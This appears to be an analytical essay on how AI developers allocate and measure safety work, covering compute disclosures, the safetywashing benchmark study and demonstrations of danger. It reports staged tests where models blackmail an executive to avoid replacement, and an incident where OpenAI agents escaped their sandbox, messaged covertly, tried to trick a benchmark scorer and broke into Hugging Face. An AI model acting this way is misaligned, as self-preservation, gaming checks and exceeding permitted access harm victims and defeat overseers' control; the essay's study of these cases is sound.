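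*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a common method for measuring how companies use their compute. Each company would log how many hours its chips spent on each job, adjust for the type of chip, and separate capability research from everything else. This partly avoids having to define safety, though someone still has to classify work that is only partly capability research. Capability research takes 66% of compute in one of the paper's invented disclosures and 20% in another, which assumes an agreement to slow down.

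Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand companies determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's whole reported share for safety research.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with ability

Counting results instead of spending would avoid some of these problems, but results are hard to separate from general progress too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability, and defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

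They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics and medical exams. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single ability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the original scores. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

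| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding a conversation in the way people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
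| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The first four benchmarks in the table correlated with general ability at least as closely as the general-ability benchmarks correlated with one another on average (67.5%). A developer could improve its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, though the larger model would probably do worse on sycophancy.

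Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's use of the bias test BBQ as an example of misuse. The company reported scores on BBQ's second set of questions as a safety result, although the test's designers had added that set for comparison. Its questions include the facts needed to answer them, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

A correlation between ability and safety scores across models doesn't show that ability produced the safer behaviour. Richer developers may train larger models and also do more safety training, and both scores would then rise together even if each took separate work. Anthropic argued in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, real safety progress could come with greater ability.

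Another limit of the method is that a ranking of many different models can easily hide an effect like the one found with InstructGPT, where human feedback changed which answers people preferred far more than a hundredfold difference in model size did. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's probability estimates. The score can fairly compare ways of improving one model's estimates, but across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy. Ren and colleagues also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

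Their strongest models, such as Llama-3 70B, were far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact percentages are out of date. Some of the same researchers later built MASK (2025), a benchmark that identifies what a model believes and then tests whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, which supports the original advice to measure accuracy and honesty separately. In a wider review the same year, Bean and colleagues examined 445 language model benchmarks and found that many poorly defined the ability they were meant to measure, so the problem extends beyond safety.

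### Visibility or spillovers

These figures only weakly test the two explanations for the neglect of safety, that its results are hard to see and that rivals share its benefits. OpenAI's monitoring fits both explanations because it produces numbers that managers can read and mainly protects the company's own systems.

The 80 published papers are weak evidence that spillovers are not the main problem, because three competitors funded research and then published it. But publishing helps them recruit, and they can choose to publish the research that would harm them least to share. Delaney and colleagues identified three subjects with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: models deliberately trained to misbehave for study, the safety of groups of AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. Developers have since published much more on the first, so commercial incentives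 poorly predicted research on that subject.

Spending on protection against theft would be a much better test, because the two explanations predict opposite results, but developers don't publish those budgets. No one can yet check whether companies with a larger share of the market do more general safety research either, because only Anthropic has disclosed a share.

### A low share and an undervalued one

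Developers undervalue safety work if moving another chip or researcher to it would do more good. A share of 6% doesn't show whether that is the case. A hospital spends a tiny part of its budget on soap, but doubling the amount would achieve nothing if everyone already washed their hands. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The share of compute Anthropic devotes to safety is far below that, but whether a third is right depends on what the extra work would accomplish.

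Gan tries to calculate how much compute should go to safety, and whether the extra should come from customers or from capability research. The model starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. It assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. If customers give up enough compute to lower the value of their services by 11.5% while the technology is advancing, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the chance of losing control falls to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers that chance to 51%. In a less pessimistic version that starts at 25%, doing more of the research early lowers the chance to 14%.

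Taking the compute from capability research reduces the danger about 25% more per unit than taking it from customers, but it delays the end of that research, when its chips become available to customers. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, the delay would hurt them more than giving up compute now. Below that share, some of the compute should come from capability research.

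The answer changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. In that case, capability research should give up as much compute as customers could use later. Anthropic spent at least 62% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure supports taking compute from capability research, but it includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone may still be below 64%.

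The reductions in danger depend heavily on assumptions about how safety research works. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute given to safety. Nearly tripling safety's share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. Gan set the value of that learning to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 40%. If that judgement is right, moving more compute to safety looks very worthwhile. But the model assumes that safety research is this productive, so its results are not evidence that it is.

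The chip requests that OpenAI's managers refused are better evidence of undervaluation than the missing percentage, because they show that safety researchers had work they could not do. But managers also refuse capability researchers' requests when chips are scarce. A developer's records could show whether managers refused safety projects more often than equally promising capability projects, and whether the gap widened before a launch or a funding round.

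## Demonstrations of danger: when safety work has something to show

A safety team that asks its managers for chips can show them a model misbehaving, even though it can't show them a disaster that its earlier work prevented.

Safety researchers can demonstrate a danger, for example by filming a model as it breaks into a test computer. They can also demonstrate a safeguard by repeating the test with a monitor that stops the attack. But nobody can show an audience that a safeguard prevented a real disaster, because the audience would have to see what would have happened without it. Researchers can only estimate such benefits across many cases, as Healy and Malhotra did for disaster preparedness.

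A demonstration of danger can also make a model look powerful, which may suit a company that needs to raise money.

### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known staged demonstration of danger is *Agentic misalignment*, in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in 2025. Each model handled email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time.

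The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic disclosed this and said that steering all misbehaviour into one act made the models easier to compare. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the models did not misbehave. The experiment therefore shows that models could choose blackmail under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time.

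The tests led to changes in training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) explains that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which did not prepare models to act as agents. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, and Anthropic says the processes it set up in response have become standard.

A perfect score on a safety test demonstrates a safeguard, but it has the same weakness as a benchmark score because a developer can train for the test. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

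Anthropic therefore looked for training material that did not resemble the test. In one experiment, examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset 1/28 the size, in which the model advised users who faced an ethical dilemma. This result is better evidence that the safeguard works, because the model had not practised the test situation.

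Anthropic still says its audits can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in staged tests of newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public because the model was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

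Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. Their task was to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

Each discovery was a reason for caution and also advertised the model. The announcement included programming benchmarks on which Mythos Preview scored higher than any previous model. It also listed prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which participants would pay once their credits ran out.

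In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

To attack a system, hackers need to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a large improvement in both abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each.

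The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one score. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The sceptics who had seen little difference between the two models were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

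It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype. It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

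The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the technology reporter Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the question that matters most to a bank or a power company.

### A warning that was also publicity

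The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Restricting access to a model makes it both more intriguing and harder to check, although the institute's tests partly address the complaint.

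If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have made the same announcement and sold the model to everyone. Instead, it gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months. That looks like a real sacrifice, though a smaller one if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve a large model widely, since it might then have preferred a few customers paying high prices anyway. The warning did not scare off investors, who joined Anthropic's huge May funding round about seven weeks later. The company's rapidly growing revenue is enough to explain their interest.

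The restriction also seems to have worked as a warning. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that key people who had refused to believe earlier warnings now believed them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk. The restriction probably served as both publicity and a warning, with the publicity helping the warning reach people who could act on it.

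Repairs have received much less attention than discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, AI was finding so many flaws by May that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers by early June, 97 of them fixed. Five months into the project, VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* counted 26,153 claimed findings. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public record of disclosures, and maintainers had fixed 202.

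These figures may understate the benefit, because companies can repair their own software without appearing in that record, and some findings may not be real flaws. Still, maintainers seem to need the most help with the work that is hardest to show off. Anthropic's free credits were worth 25 times as much as its donations, although the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price and can also help partners write repairs.

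### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months after the Mythos announcement, an accident at OpenAI revealed a similar danger. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks in Epoch AI's review. Its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave one another messages. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The aim the agents most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could trick it. The break-in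 did not improve their scores, because OpenAI was using a different scorer without the check they were trying to defeat.

The benchmark was part of the problem. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 tasks were possible, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Flawed tasks had made SWE-bench scores misleading, but in ExploitGym, tasks that may have been impossible also encouraged dangerous behaviour.

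OpenAI's staff had seen smaller signs of danger. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

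The blackmail tests and the break-in are useful as evidence for different reasons. Anthropic could remove the threat from its scenario to see whether the behaviour stopped, and it published the code so that others could repeat the tests, but a sceptic could call the situation contrived. That objection doesn't apply to the break-in, which happened at a real company. However, the agents at OpenAI had weaker safeguards than public products, very long working times and some tasks that may have been impossible. Because these conditions were all present at once, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

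OpenAI also kept some control over how the public learned about the accident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers events only up to 13 July, before agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face could publish its own evidence, but if the damage had stayed inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's account. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

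### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI made larger and faster changes after the break-in than Anthropic reported after the blackmail tests, but it was also preparing Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra as reasons for the new safeguards. OpenAI's two accounts attribute the main changes as follows.

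| Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| An immediate halt to research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| A two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August | The break-in and Astra |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The break-in and Astra |
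| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Astra |
| More training to stop safely at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions | Mainly the break-in |
| Clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | The break-in |

The pause was OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its existing policy already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level, so Astra might have led to a pause even without a break-in. The immediate halt is easier to attribute to the accident, because OpenAI did not reach its judgement about Astra until 7 August.

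The effect on staffing is uncertain. OpenAI says it moved people to security, safety and alignment, but doesn't say how many. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports that in the same month OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups. The change could spread responsibility more widely or weaken it.

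After OpenAI disclosed the accident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One company's accident can thus give another a chance to advertise its safety. The leading developers all signed a letter about "pacing" AI development, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped.

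OpenAI then demonstrated a safeguard by running its monitoring system on records of the incident, and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident, so the test was easier than detecting a new kind of misbehaviour would be. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had not acted effectively on the signs in May and June.

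### Whether warnings feed hype

In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel criticised what he called "criti-hype", which is criticism that accepts a company's grand claims and turns them into warnings. For example, a campaigner who says that an app can control how people vote is also advertising it to politicians who want votes.

Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, argues that such warnings spread because people have limited attention and frightening numbers attract it. A 2013 Oxford study estimated that computers could take over 47% of American jobs, and news of it eventually appeared almost everywhere. A 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, got almost no coverage. Audétat says the mostly gloomy hype of those years attracted investment, but doesn't measure how much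 of that investment was due to the gloom.

Audétat also argues that the excitement faded in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and a scandal broke over the political use of Facebook data. If so, predictions of enormous disruption helped the industry, but visible harm reduced enthusiasm. That difference matters for AI developers. Anthropic's warning about Mythos presented a powerful model under the company's control, while the break-in showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

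Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If Anthropic is right, this is an unusually literal case of a performative expectation, because writing that expected AI to behave badly helped cause the bad behavior.

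A warning can be true even if it helps the company that makes it, so the charge of criti-hype is a reason to check the claim. Epoch AI's check found more support for Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws than for its claim about finding them, so the charge of exaggeration fits only part of what Anthropic said. Informed observers disagreed about the balance. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50", while Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought the model probably showed that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold.

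Who presents the danger also matters. In *Theatres of Failure*, Perriam (2018) studied how people publicly demonstrate that something has gone wrong, from late trains to insecure internet-connected devices. When commuters complain on social media, they show the problem to the organisation responsible and draw in a wider audience. Hugging Face's disclosure was similar because the victim announced the harm. With Mythos, the company that warned of the danger also built the model, chose who could test it and sold access to it. Outsiders therefore had more reason to want independent tests.

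### Whether money follows the risks that film well

A break-in or a blackmail threat makes a clear story, with a victim and a moment when something goes wrong. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients may do more harm, but there is no dramatic event to show. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Vinsel has complained of a similar bias among researchers, who study fashionable new technologies and neglect those already causing harm.

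In July, OpenAI responded to the break-in far more forcefully than it had to the quieter signs in May, which fits the idea that vivid dangers attract resources. But the break-in was also much more serious, and OpenAI had its own interest in better security, which protects its systems. Anthropic's training delay in November is a counterexample, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

Researchers could test the idea by asking experts to rate the severity of many AI risks, then comparing spending on risks with similar ratings but very different amounts of video and news coverage. They would have to allow for how easily each problem can be solved, because money may reasonably go where it will achieve more. If spending on a risk rose after a dramatic demonstration and fell once coverage faded, while the experts' ratings stayed the same, attention would explain the spending better than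 danger would.
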